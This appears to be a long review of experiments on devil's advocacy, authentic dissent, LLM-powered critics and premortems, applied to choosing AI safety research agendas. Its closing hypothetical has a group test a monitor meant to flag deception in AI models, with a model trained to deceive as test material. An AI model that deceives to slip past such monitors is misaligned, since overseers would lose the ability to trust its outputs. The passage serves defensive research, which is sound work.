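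Expert ratings of a research agenda can be a poor guide to whether it is right. A panel could have rated MIRI's 2014 agenda for clarity and plausibility as soon as it appeared, but would have had to guess whether the research would succeed. Judges also bring their field's assumptions, so they might give a low score to an agenda that rejects one of those assumptions and turns out to be correct. A critic who talked the group out of that agenda would have raised the group's score but made its decision worse.

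The ratings may also favour the procedures being tested. Both forms of opposition direct people's attention to assumptions, and the judges then rate those assumptions. A group that has spent its time on them should score well, whether or not its recommendation would work any better in practice.

Business cases also leave out much of what makes research agendas hard. Simko points out that a group can exhaust a case in a few hours and never faces the consequences of its decision. Schweiger and Sandberg acknowledge that their participants got all their information from one source, whereas real decision makers have to work out what they need to know and where to find it, which is much of the work in research.

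Simko replaced the judges with a computerised business game, in which teams run a company over several simulated years and the program calculates their return on investment. Simko ran the experiment separately with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and dialectical inquiry did better than consensus. Removing the judges is an improvement, but the players still face fixed rules and get quick feedback, whereas a research group may work for a decade before it learns whether its main assumption was true.

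Objective measures also need careful interpretation. In Chanin and Simko's earlier experiment with a similar game, groups that used dialectical inquiry budgeted more for factories and for research and development than the other groups did. Chanin and Simko interpreted this as better positioning for the long term. They may be right, but spending more on research is only wise if the research is worth the money, which a review of a research agenda is supposed to determine.

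### Opposition, or just more careful work?

Groups that use devil's advocacy may also differ from consensus groups in other ways. They work in two subgroups, finish a complete draft early and then go over it again, and may spend longer on the problem. Any of these could improve a decision without anyone playing the opponent. A clean test would give some groups the same schedule and hours, but ask the second subgroup only to review the draft and give its honest opinion.

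In *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, Fjermestad (2005) compared two procedures in online groups whose members contributed at different times. Some groups used dialectical inquiry, and others used "constructive consensus", a deliberate procedure for reaching agreement without opposing sides. The experiment found no difference in how effective their decisions were. The dialectical groups needed more meeting time, and their members thought they had evaluated the options more deeply. If this result holds up, much of the advantage of structured conflict over ordinary consensus may come from having a procedure at all. But the experiment tested only dialectical inquiry in online groups, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of a devil's advocate in a live meeting.

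The managers in the 1989 experiment made better decisions as they gained experience, whether they used consensus or either of the two forms of opposition.

The 1978 shop experiment, however, is some evidence that the content of a good critique helps beyond the extra structure. All the students faced the same eight rounds of decisions, and those who read a critique still earned more than those who read only the expert's plan. They had more to read, but so did the students with a counterplan, who earned less.

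Simko also tried a variation called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups each prepare a plan, then swap plans and argue for each other's recommendations. This is a very pure form of assigned advocacy, since people defend a plan they didn't write and may not like. It did about as well as dialectical inquiry, and members perceived significantly less conflict. Apparently, people didn't need to argue for their own plan to get the benefit. However, Simko didn't include anyone who sincerely rejected both plans, which is the kind of critic a closed group is most likely to lack.

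### Time, satisfaction and commitment

The extra hours should matter little to a group that can spare an afternoon for a decision about the next five years. Practice also reduced the time the managers in the 1989 experiment needed. The effects on satisfaction and commitment could be more serious, because staff who don't accept an agenda may pursue it half-heartedly or leave.

The evidence on acceptance and satisfaction is mixed. The 1986 and 1989 experiments found lower acceptance, as did Fjermestad's study of online groups, whose members were also less willing to work together again after dialectical inquiry. Chanin and Simko's participants were instead more satisfied with both forms of opposition than with consensus, and found the structured debate exhilarating. This may be because arguing is more fun in a game than over a written case, or it could be chance, given so few groups.

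Lower acceptance isn't always a drawback, either, because someone who has just heard the best objections to a plan ought to be less sure of it. In the experiments by Schweiger and his co-authors, members of consensus groups were more attached to their decisions, even though the judges rated those decisions as worse. A research group might prefer staff who work on the agenda while remembering what could be wrong with it, as long as they can still work with the people who raised the objections.

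Laboratory groups offer little guidance on that last point. Simko notes that a student who says they would like to keep working with the group may be thinking of the others as classmates, and that everyone knows the course will end. Members of a small closed group may share an office for years, and someone who attacks a colleague's plan may soon need that colleague's help.

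## Experiments comparing appointed critics with people who really disagree

A group that appoints a devil's advocate usually does better than one with no critic, at least on business cases. But sometimes a group can find someone who really thinks its plan is wrong, and it matters whether that person's objections help more than the same objections from a colleague playing a part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues at Berkeley published two experiments in 2001 that tested this by keeping the arguments identical and changing only what participants believed about the person making them. Psychologists in Germany then studied groups whose members really disagreed, and since 2024 several teams have used a language model as the devil's advocate.

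### Identical arguments, sincere or assigned

Nemeth describes the first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to a top band of more than $525,000. Everyone favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers expected from pretests.

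The messages participants saw from the other three actually came from a script. Two always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. Participants who saw the dissent were led to believe either that it was sincere or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth calls this bolstering, and it is roughly the opposite of what people hope for when they appoint an advocate.

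Some bolstering may be reasonable. Someone whose job is to argue for a high award has presumably looked for the best arguments, so a listener who finds them weak has some reason to feel more confident. The injury case also had no correct award, so the experiment can't show that the people who thought about both sides judged it better.

The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether an advocate does better when listeners know what the advocate really believes. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one version the accomplice was simply a dissenter. In the other three the experimenter asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know the accomplice's real view, knew that it matched the majority's, or knew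 that the accomplice believed the objections. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

The sincere dissenter prompted more solutions than any of the three advocates did, and more creative ones on a measure that combined quantity with quality. The three advocates didn't differ from one another on any measure, although almost everyone had expected the advocate's real view to matter.

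The advocate who believed the objections is the most puzzling case, because listeners knew that this advocate had disagreed with the majority before taking on the role. They should have learned as much from this advocate's objection as from the sincere dissenter's. Nemeth suggests that role-players don't show the same courage, and that people engage differently with someone they have no hope of persuading. If so, merely asking a person to object can weaken the objection. That is a concern for companies that employ sincere critics as red teams, although a red team, unlike Nemeth's advocates, can usually report that it found nothing wrong.

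Nemeth's account gives the direction of these effects but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the study may have found no difference between the three advocates because it had too few participants to detect one. Mill also expected sincere critics to know their argument better, and the script removed that advantage. The gap between sincere and appointed critics could therefore be wider outside the laboratory.

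Both experiments measured what individuals wrote afterwards, not the quality of a group's decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues pointed out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that encountering a dissenting opinion on one's own may differ from arguing about it in a group. They also questioned whether more creative solutions are necessarily better.

### Real disagreement and the search for evidence

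Research groups, like other groups, are prone to look for evidence that supports what they already favour. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested two remedies for this bias on 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They asked people which option they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

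Real disagreement was better than devil's advocacy at preventing a one-sided search. This comparison is closer to working life than Nemeth's, since the participants had jobs and argued with real people. It is also fairly small, with 201 people in 67 groups of three, or about 17 groups for each of the four combinations.

Confidence was an important part of the explanation. Groups with a real dissenter presumably felt less sure of their choice and so had more reason to look at evidence against it. This would be sensible if they treated a colleague's sincere disagreement as evidence and an appointed advocate's objection as part of the job.

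Assigned and authentic dissent may also work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to persist with, or invest more in, a losing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. As in the 2002 experiment, some groups agreed at the start and others didn't, and some of each kind had an appointed devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

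One possible reason is that the procedure made groups spend time on doubts that a member already had. If so, an advocate will help least where everyone agrees, which is where a group is most likely to think it needs one. MIRI's staff were like-minded, so it probably had less disagreement of this kind to draw out. But persisting after losses isn't always a mistake. Greitemeyer and colleagues discussed whether their groups were behaving rationally, and a research group might ask the same about itself, since hard problems often take years of failure to solve.

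### Dissenters who are also wrong

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps a group even when no member starts out with the right answer. They had groups of three students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points per candidate, selected so that C looked worse than the rest. The group could find the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew, a kind of task psychologists call a hidden profile.

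The results from 135 groups depended heavily on the members' initial preferences. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose C, the correct candidate. When they disagreed but nobody preferred C, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When they disagreed and one of them already preferred C, 26 of 42 did (62%). It made no difference whether one student disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another. The other 19 groups received all the information from the start, and all chose C.

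The benefit of a dissenter with the right answer is large and statistically clear, but the benefit of disagreement alone is much less certain. The gap between 7% and 26% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 35 percentage points, and one more correct choice among the 28 groups that agreed would have made it statistically insignificant. The experimenters also formed groups partly according to students' preferences. Students who preferred C despite the misleading information may have been better judges of candidates, which could explain some of the advantage of the groups that included them.

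Videotapes of the discussions suggest that a mistaken dissenter could help by prompting fuller discussion. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They also brought up more of the available information (71%, compared with 54%) and repeated facts more often. In one of the groups that agreed, members stated their preferences, found that they matched and stopped without exchanging any information. In the statistical analysis, fuller discussion explained why groups with only mistaken dissenters talked more about C, and talking more about C explained why they chose C more often.

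None of these groups had a devil's advocate, so the experiment doesn't show that authentic dissent is better than assigned dissent. Its explanation, that dissent keeps a group talking, is mildly encouraging for appointed critics, who can do the same. But *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), in reviewing attempts to improve such decisions, describes a 2006 experiment in which Greitemeyer and others assigned each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. Members shared more of what only they knew, but their groups did not make better choices.

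Experiments testing whether real disagreement helps groups solve hidden-profile tasks have had mixed results. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the task in 1985, expected groups with rival factions to do better than groups that agreed. Instead, 12% of the groups with factions solved it, compared with 24% of the others, although the method used to create disagreement worked poorly. In a 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck, Schulz-Hardt and others, none of the groups that agreed succeeded, and at most 5% of those with a lone dissenter did. Half of the groups in which all three members disagreed succeeded, but there were only three candidates, so one member of each of these groups had preferred the best candidate from the start.

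Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tested the idea at a different university and found that real disagreement improved decisions only in groups that hadn't been trained to avoid biased discussion. The training led people to discuss more information but didn't improve their decisions. Klocke also found that good decisions were associated with how individuals evaluated the information, not with how the group exchanged it, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation from the 2006 videotapes. So there is decent evidence that real disagreement helps groups pool what they know, but it is much less clear why, or how often a mistaken dissenter is enough to help.

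### Do devil's advocates work?

Nemeth's findings have reached the public as the claim that devil's advocates don't work. The headline of Schlitz's interview with Nemeth in Spirituality & Health tells readers to stop playing devil's advocate, and the introduction warns that the practice can lead to bad decisions.

The 2001 experiments don't support such a strong claim. They measured thoughts and solutions, and their main finding is that an advocate did less than a sincere dissenter. A manager who has no dissenter available needs to know whether appointing an advocate is better than having no critic. The earlier business-case experiments tested this, and the results usually favoured the advocate. However, Nicholson and colleagues note that in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions but also reported more personal friction than teams that discussed the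 problem freely.

The narrower claim, that authentic dissent opens people's minds more than assigned dissent does, has better support. Experiments in two countries found this effect in the thoughts people listed, the solutions they proposed and the information they looked for. But the scripted comparison comes from a single laboratory. The German experiments support the general idea, but they changed both the setting and the outcome, so they didn't repeat Nemeth's test. None of these experiments made the most important comparison, which would give groups identical arguments from either a sincere critic or an appointed one and count which groups reached the right answer.

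The comparison can also mislead as practical advice, because a sincere dissenter can be harder to find than a devil's advocate. Any group can quickly appoint one of its members as devil's advocate, but if all the members agree, a closed group can only get sincere dissent by showing private work to an outsider.

A group may decide that even a sincere critic's objection is irrelevant. Nemeth tells how the Catholic Church, which had dropped its devil's advocate in 1983, invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. Hitchens was a fierce and sincere critic. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism, and the Church concluded that his argument was irrelevant. An AI group could treat an outsider's objection to its goals in a similar way.

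A group that can't find a dissenter might try to make its members more willing to disagree. Nicholson and colleagues report that Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001) compared groups with a norm of critical thinking against groups with a norm of consensus, and that the critical groups did better on a hidden profile task. According to Klocke, the researchers created the critical norm by having groups first discuss a policy proposal that nearly everyone disliked. This is easy to do, and the objections that follow are people's own. But it can only bring out objections that someone in the group can think of.

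### Language models as the devil's advocate

A language model has some advantages as an appointed critic. It has no career to protect, and colleagues needn't worry about working with it afterwards. A group that runs a model on its own computers can also show it confidential work without involving an outsider. But everyone knows that the model objects because it was told to, and Nemeth's human devil's advocates did badly under the same condition.

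Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, had groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The groups saw predictions from an AI system that was right only 66% of the time. A separate chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, then objected either to that system's recommendation or to the majority's opinion. When the chatbot challenged the recommendation and replied to people's arguments, groups became better at judging when to rely on the system. When it challenged the majority, as a devil's advocate normally does, it had no significant effect on that judgment. GPT-3.5 is several generations behind the models available in late 2026, so weak arguments may partly explain the lack of effect.

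Members who had talked with the most useful version rated their own decisions and teamwork lowest, even though their decisions were the best. If that holds more widely, a research group shouldn't judge its critics by how well people thought the meeting went.

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI critic affects a person who already disagrees. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The materials led juniors to prefer a more ambitious option than the seniors did, and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group completed one task without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI was a chatbot that posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. Juniors in these groups were more satisfied with the decision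 and felt less marginalised with the chatbot than without it.

In the other groups, juniors could also send their objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Lee and colleagues expected this to protect juniors. Instead, juniors' ratings of psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt expressing disagreement, fell by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Several said the group had dismissed or overlooked the messages. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the whole experiment, about 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preference.

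This resembles Nemeth's result, because an objection that a person actually held seems to have had less influence when it appeared to come from a machine. It is a less clean test, though, because the juniors' opinions came from roles assigned by the experimenters, and no group heard the same objection both from the chatbot and openly from the junior. Still, a closed group that wants to protect nervous dissenters should be careful about passing their objections through an AI critic that senior staff have learned to ignore.

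An AI critic might be more useful as support for a human dissenter. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an earlier study of an AI devil's advocate, a junior participant said its objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Juniors' psychological safety rose slightly but not significantly. Another participant reported ignoring the chatbot more as the discussion went on. Nemeth told Schlitz that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people, even if the challenger is wrong. A model might be able to provide that first challenge, but the people who really disagree would then have to make their own case.

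The largest improvement in decisions came from an experiment in which the model helped run the discussion as well as raising objections. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a university lecturer. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing which candidate was best. It could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Of the groups with the model, 56.5% agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without it. The rate was the same whether the model wrote to each member privately or to the whole group.

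Most participants in the groups with GPT-5 received a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also received a summary, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the gain may also have come from easier agreement, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Their members started with different preferred candidates, so these groups already had the kind of real disagreement that helped in the German experiments. The result is good evidence that a model can help a group that disagrees to share information and reach a conclusion, but weaker evidence that it can help a group whose members all start with the same mistaken view.

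Alsobay and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found no such benefit in an earlier, larger experiment with 1,475 people in 281 groups. The groups chose a city for a sporting event with no help, a single message encouraging them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Facilitation increased information sharing but had no significant effect on the final choice. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator may have done better because it matched each intervention to a known problem in group discussion. Their newer model and different task could also have contributed.

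None of these experiments compared an AI critic with a sincere human making the same arguments. In all of them the model was told to raise counterarguments, so its objections are weak evidence of whether it would have endorsed the plan if asked for an honest verdict. A group could ask for that verdict instead. It could also run the model on dozens of old research agendas and count how often it objects to those that failed and to those that succeeded, provided the model doesn't know how they turned out. Few human reviewers would have time for such a test, and without one a group can only guess how much weight to give a reviewer's objection.

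## Experiments on premortems and their use on research projects

In a premortem, everyone in the room spends a few minutes objecting to the plan, so nobody has to argue with a colleague or object alone, as a devil's advocate usually does. Klein devised the method more than 30 years ago, and managers like it. Many of them have read that it makes people 30% better at identifying why plans fail, a figure from an experiment that counted reasons without checking whether they were good.

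### How to run one

In the core of Klein's procedure, the leader announces that the plan has failed, everyone privately lists reasons, and the team pools them. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Introduction to research* gives a fuller version, adapted from Klein's book *The Power of Intuition*. After pooling the lists, the team picks the three reasons that worry it most, decides what to do about them, and arranges a second meeting for the rest. It then rereads the list regularly, because some problems only start to show later.

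In the 2007 article, the project manager instead takes the list away and looks for ways to strengthen the plan. A research group should prefer the version in which the team decides, because the manager often wrote the plan and may not be the best judge of which objections matter.

A handout from the US National Weather Service has the leader announce the failure by looking into a crystal ball, which shows a complete, embarrassing disaster but not its cause. McDermott (2023), who uses premortems at the American research organisation MITRE, gives people two minutes to list causes privately and asks them to be more specific than "budget, time, or management". At the end of the session, they spend two more minutes writing down what they themselves could do to prevent the failure.

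Klein thinks investors often misuse premortems, and wrote a paper about it, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*, with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who also taught finance. In *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast, the three discussed when the method falls short. Klein had already warned in his 2007 article against what is probably the easiest mistake, which is leaving out the announcement that the plan has failed. In a premortem, the leader makes that announcement and then asks what went wrong. If the leader only asks what might go wrong, the team is holding an ordinary critique.

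### Certainty and safety

There are two main explanations for why premortems might work. One is that people find it easier to explain something that has happened than to speculate about something that might. The other is that people already have doubts, and a premortem makes it safe to voice them.

Klein demonstrated the second at a 2022 conference class that McDermott attended. Klein showed the audience an agenda for the session and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When Klein then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott had noticed some oddities but assumed Klein had a reason for them. Junior staff at a research group might well assume the same of its founder.

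If premortems work because they treat failure as certain, they should help even someone working alone. If they work because they make it safe to voice doubts, they should help most in groups whose members have doubts they haven't raised, and a solitary researcher should gain little.

People can voice a doubt safely in a premortem partly because everyone has to come up with a reason the project might fail, so nobody can tell which doubts are sincere. Advocates of the method rarely mention that this also hides useful information. A sincere objection is evidence of a flaw in a way that an invented one isn't. A leader can recover some of this information afterwards by asking people to mark, anonymously, the reasons they really believe.

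People may also speak more freely about problems if they know they will get a chance to fix them. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a workshop on governing AI in which groups first looked for ways to misuse a proposed capability and later worked on reducing those risks. Its organisers observed that groups discussed problems more candidly when they knew from the outset that the second stage was coming. The workshop was a pilot without a comparison group, and it wasn't a premortem. Still, it is easy to tell people the whole schedule at the start.

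### The 30% figure

Klein's article says that a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. In *The premortem*, Collins writes that the study actually found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues didn't assess the quality of those reasons, so the word "correctly" has no support.

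If a team would ordinarily list ten reasons its project might fail, the result suggests that it might list thirteen after a premortem prompt. The extra three could include the actual cause of a later failure, or they could all be unimportant.

Other writers have repeated the figure, sometimes to make a stronger claim. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends premortems to machine-learning researchers on the grounds that prospective hindsight can improve the ability to identify reasons by 30%. In *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health research team says the 1989 study found a 30% gain in how accurately people identify future outcomes. That would mean premortems improve forecasts, which nobody had tested.

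According to Collins, the effect depended on whether the event had definitely happened. If that is right, the crystal ball and the imagined date mainly help people treat the failure as settled, and a leader who finds them silly can leave them out.

### Effects on confidence

The best-supported finding is that people feel less confident in a plan after a premortem. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The students did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. A team that only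 lists reasons its plan could fail may therefore end up less confident in the plan than a team that also looks for fixes.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott ran a smaller study in 2020 (*Premortem*). They gave 53 students an email from their university's computing department, which warned of a possible security breach and told them to change their password within five days. Some students did a premortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed, while others imagined that it had succeeded and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, p = 0.024).

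A second experiment, with 43 students, compared doing a premortem alone with doing one in a group. Keysor and colleagues expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference. This fits the idea that premortems work because people treat the failure as certain. But it is weak evidence against the safety explanation, because students judging a password email had no boss to offend, and an experiment of this size would often fail to detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations.

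Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, imagining a bad result and listing at least two reasons for it. The others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine one. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.

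Lowering a team's confidence makes its estimate more accurate only if the estimate was too high. Suppose two teams each put their chance of success at 80%, when it is really 50% for one and 90% for the other. Taking 20 points off both estimates brings the first team closer to the truth and moves the second further away. A research group therefore needs a premortem to lower confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. Neither the flu study nor the password study can show whether it does, because all the students in each study judged the same plan.

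### More reasons, and better ones

The evidence on what people put in their lists is more encouraging but also more mixed. Dickinson's *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (2018) summarises a 2009 experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa with 111 auditors from one large accounting firm. Auditors who used a premortem to look for possible fraud identified more risks, and better ones, than auditors who brainstormed.

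Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came closer to checking whether the reasons were right. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. According to Collins's account of the design, teams of four to six learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams produced more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and suggested more effective changes to the plan.

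The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also check whether teams had listed the serious problems that the original planners missed. Premortem teams listed these problems more often. This is the nearest thing in the literature to a test of accuracy. But there were only about ten teams per technique, and no team member had written the torpedo plan. People who have spent a year on an agenda may be slower to see its faults than visitors who learned of it less than an hour ago.

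Asking people to imagine the worst case might work nearly as well as a premortem. Two experiments at Michigan Technological University compared the two methods. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the methods produced statistically similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex, unfamiliar plan and gave more reasons with the premortem. The kinds of reasons also differed in both experiments, so a group with an hour to spare could use both methods.

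Gandhi and colleagues found that participants who did a premortem blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. An AI safety group might similarly write that AI advanced faster than anyone expected, instead of writing that its method only ever worked on small models. A group that lists only outside causes has very little it can change, though some outside causes are worth planning for. Klein's article, for example, describes an executive who imagined a billion-dollar environmental project failing because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

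The largest set of records from real projects is in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy. It covers 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear site in South Carolina. The sessions took about three hours each, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, between 11 and 60 per session. Of 425 risks that ended up on the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems. Staff found the other 26% in later activity-by-activity reviews of each project, and those risks were serious about as often as the ones from the premortems.

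EFCOG concludes that premortems identify risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but its records can't support the comparison because no similar projects started with a different method. Teams also ran the premortem first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed. Even with specialists in design, construction and nuclear safety, the teams missed a quarter of the registered risks in their premortems, so a research group shouldn't treat its own list as complete either.

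### Better results

Very few experimenters have measured whether a plan works out better after a premortem. *Premortem light* (2016) reports the most direct test, in which 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

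This is good evidence for that kind of task, because the cadets had made the plans themselves and comparing each team with itself removes differences in ability between teams. But mistakes on a challenge course show up within minutes, and a premortem could prevent many of them by making a team think for a moment before acting. The same exercise might not help with an assumption that takes years to test.

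Gandhi and colleagues gave participants a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction. People who had done a premortem took no more action than the others, despite being less confident. Dickinson describes more encouraging results from a 2017 study by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford of 187 undergraduates in six classes. Student teams that held a premortem became better at seeing things from one another's perspective and took steps during the semester to improve their results. The findings may differ because the students worked in teams for months and could hold one another to what they had agreed, while Gandhi's participants worked alone on a short online task. If so, the follow-up a group arranges after a premortem may matter as much as the list of possible reasons for failure.

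### Research projects

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some research projects to a premortem and others to none, and there is certainly no such test of research agendas. There is only advice, anecdote and some use of premortems to collect opinions.

Dingledine (2018), in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, recommends a premortem before any new line of experiments. Dingledine, a pharmacologist, gave 44 scientists questions that psychologists had used decades earlier to reveal errors in students' judgment, and the scientists made much the same errors. Dingledine didn't test whether premortems reduce such errors. The recommendation rests on personal experience in the laboratory, where imagining a failed experiment often led the group to add controls, which then helped explain disappointing results.

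Klein gives one example from a research project. A senior executive imagined that the project had failed because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned a deadline during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager then changed the schedule. This was a useful problem to find, but it concerned the project's timing, not whether the research was a good idea.

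In the tobacco study's premortem, researchers asked people to imagine that a new procedure for helping patients stop smoking had failed at their clinic, and to write down why. Clinic staff are well placed to answer because they know how appointments run there, but nobody has comparable experience for judging whether a new approach to AI safety will matter in ten years.

### A premortem on a two-year safety agenda

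A hypothetical closed group of eight researchers wants to build a monitor that reads an AI model's internal activity and flags deception. They have a rough prototype, and they will count the agenda as a success if at least one AI company is using the monitor in two years. All the numbers below are invented.

Before the meeting, each researcher privately estimates the chance of success, and the estimates average 65%. The leader then explains the whole schedule, including the search for fixes and the possibility that the group will drop the agenda. Next, the leader announces that two years have passed, no company uses the monitor and nobody will fund a third year.

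Everyone spends five minutes alone writing down reasons for the project's imagined failure, and then they take turns reading them out. Somebody merges the duplicates. If a cause is outside the group's control, the others ask which of the group's own decisions left it exposed. For example, "the technology changed" becomes "we designed the monitor around one kind of model". Each person then anonymously marks the causes they actually believe. The group keeps four potentially fatal causes, estimates a probability for each, and looks for the early test that takes the least effort.

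| Cause of failure | Chance | Cheapest early test | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor slows models down too much for companies to accept | 20% | Ask engineers at three companies how much delay they would tolerate | 1 |
| Companies already have something as good | 15% | Compare the prototype with the best published monitor | 1 |
| The monitor catches the staged lies in its training data but misses other deception | 30% | Try the prototype on a model that another team trained to deceive in a different way | 3 |
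| The monitor stops working on newer models | 25% | Rebuild the prototype for the newest model with public weights | 5 |

If the causes in the table are independent, the chance that none of them applies is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75, or about 36%. That is hard to reconcile with a 65% chance of success, even though nobody thought any single cause was likely. Either the group was overconfident or it has exaggerated some of the causes, and it should work out which before going on.

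The four tests would take ten person-weeks in total, out of more than 800 that eight people will spend in two years. If the tests are reliable and the group would stop after one fatal result, it should run them in order of their chance of finding a fatal problem per week of work, highest first. The table lists them in this order, which takes 6.2 person-weeks on average, compared with 8.2 for the reverse order.

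The group should decide what counts as failing a test before running it, since people who have just seen a disappointing result are good at finding reasons to excuse it. Here it decides that the prototype must catch 75% of the other team's deceptive answers. It also agrees on three rules. If every test passes, the group continues with the agenda. If one fails and somebody can propose a fix that is easy to test, the group changes the plan. If the fix fails, or nobody has one, the group stops.

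Suppose the first two tests go well, but the prototype catches only 55% of the other team's deceptive answers. One researcher suggests training it on a much wider range of deception. The group pauses everything else for three months to try this, and writes down that it will stop if the new version still catches less than 75%. Someone who doesn't lead the project should judge the result.

A premortem tends to encourage repairs, so the rule for stopping a project needs to be explicit. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) says the aim is to improve a project's odds, and to end it early only if the obstacles leave no other rational choice. It adds that people who later hit an obstacle benefit from being able to say they foresaw it. That may keep them calm, but a research group could mistake foreseeing a problem for dealing with it.

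Early tests can also mislead, because a rough prototype might fail where a finished monitor would succeed. A strict threshold will therefore sometimes end a good agenda. Some causes of failure also have no easy test. If the group worries that a branch of mathematics will turn out to be irrelevant to the AI systems people build, it can only write down what it would expect to see in a year if that were true, and check when the year is up.

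A second session halfway through a project is worth the time. Dickinson proposes a "midmortem", drawing on Connie Gersick's 1988 field study of eight task forces, which found that teams became more open to changing course around the midpoint of a project and then settled into a way of finishing. The proposal has had little testing beyond feedback from 14 executive MBA students. For a two-year agenda, though, it would take an afternoon in month 12, when the researchers should know much more about what could go wrong.

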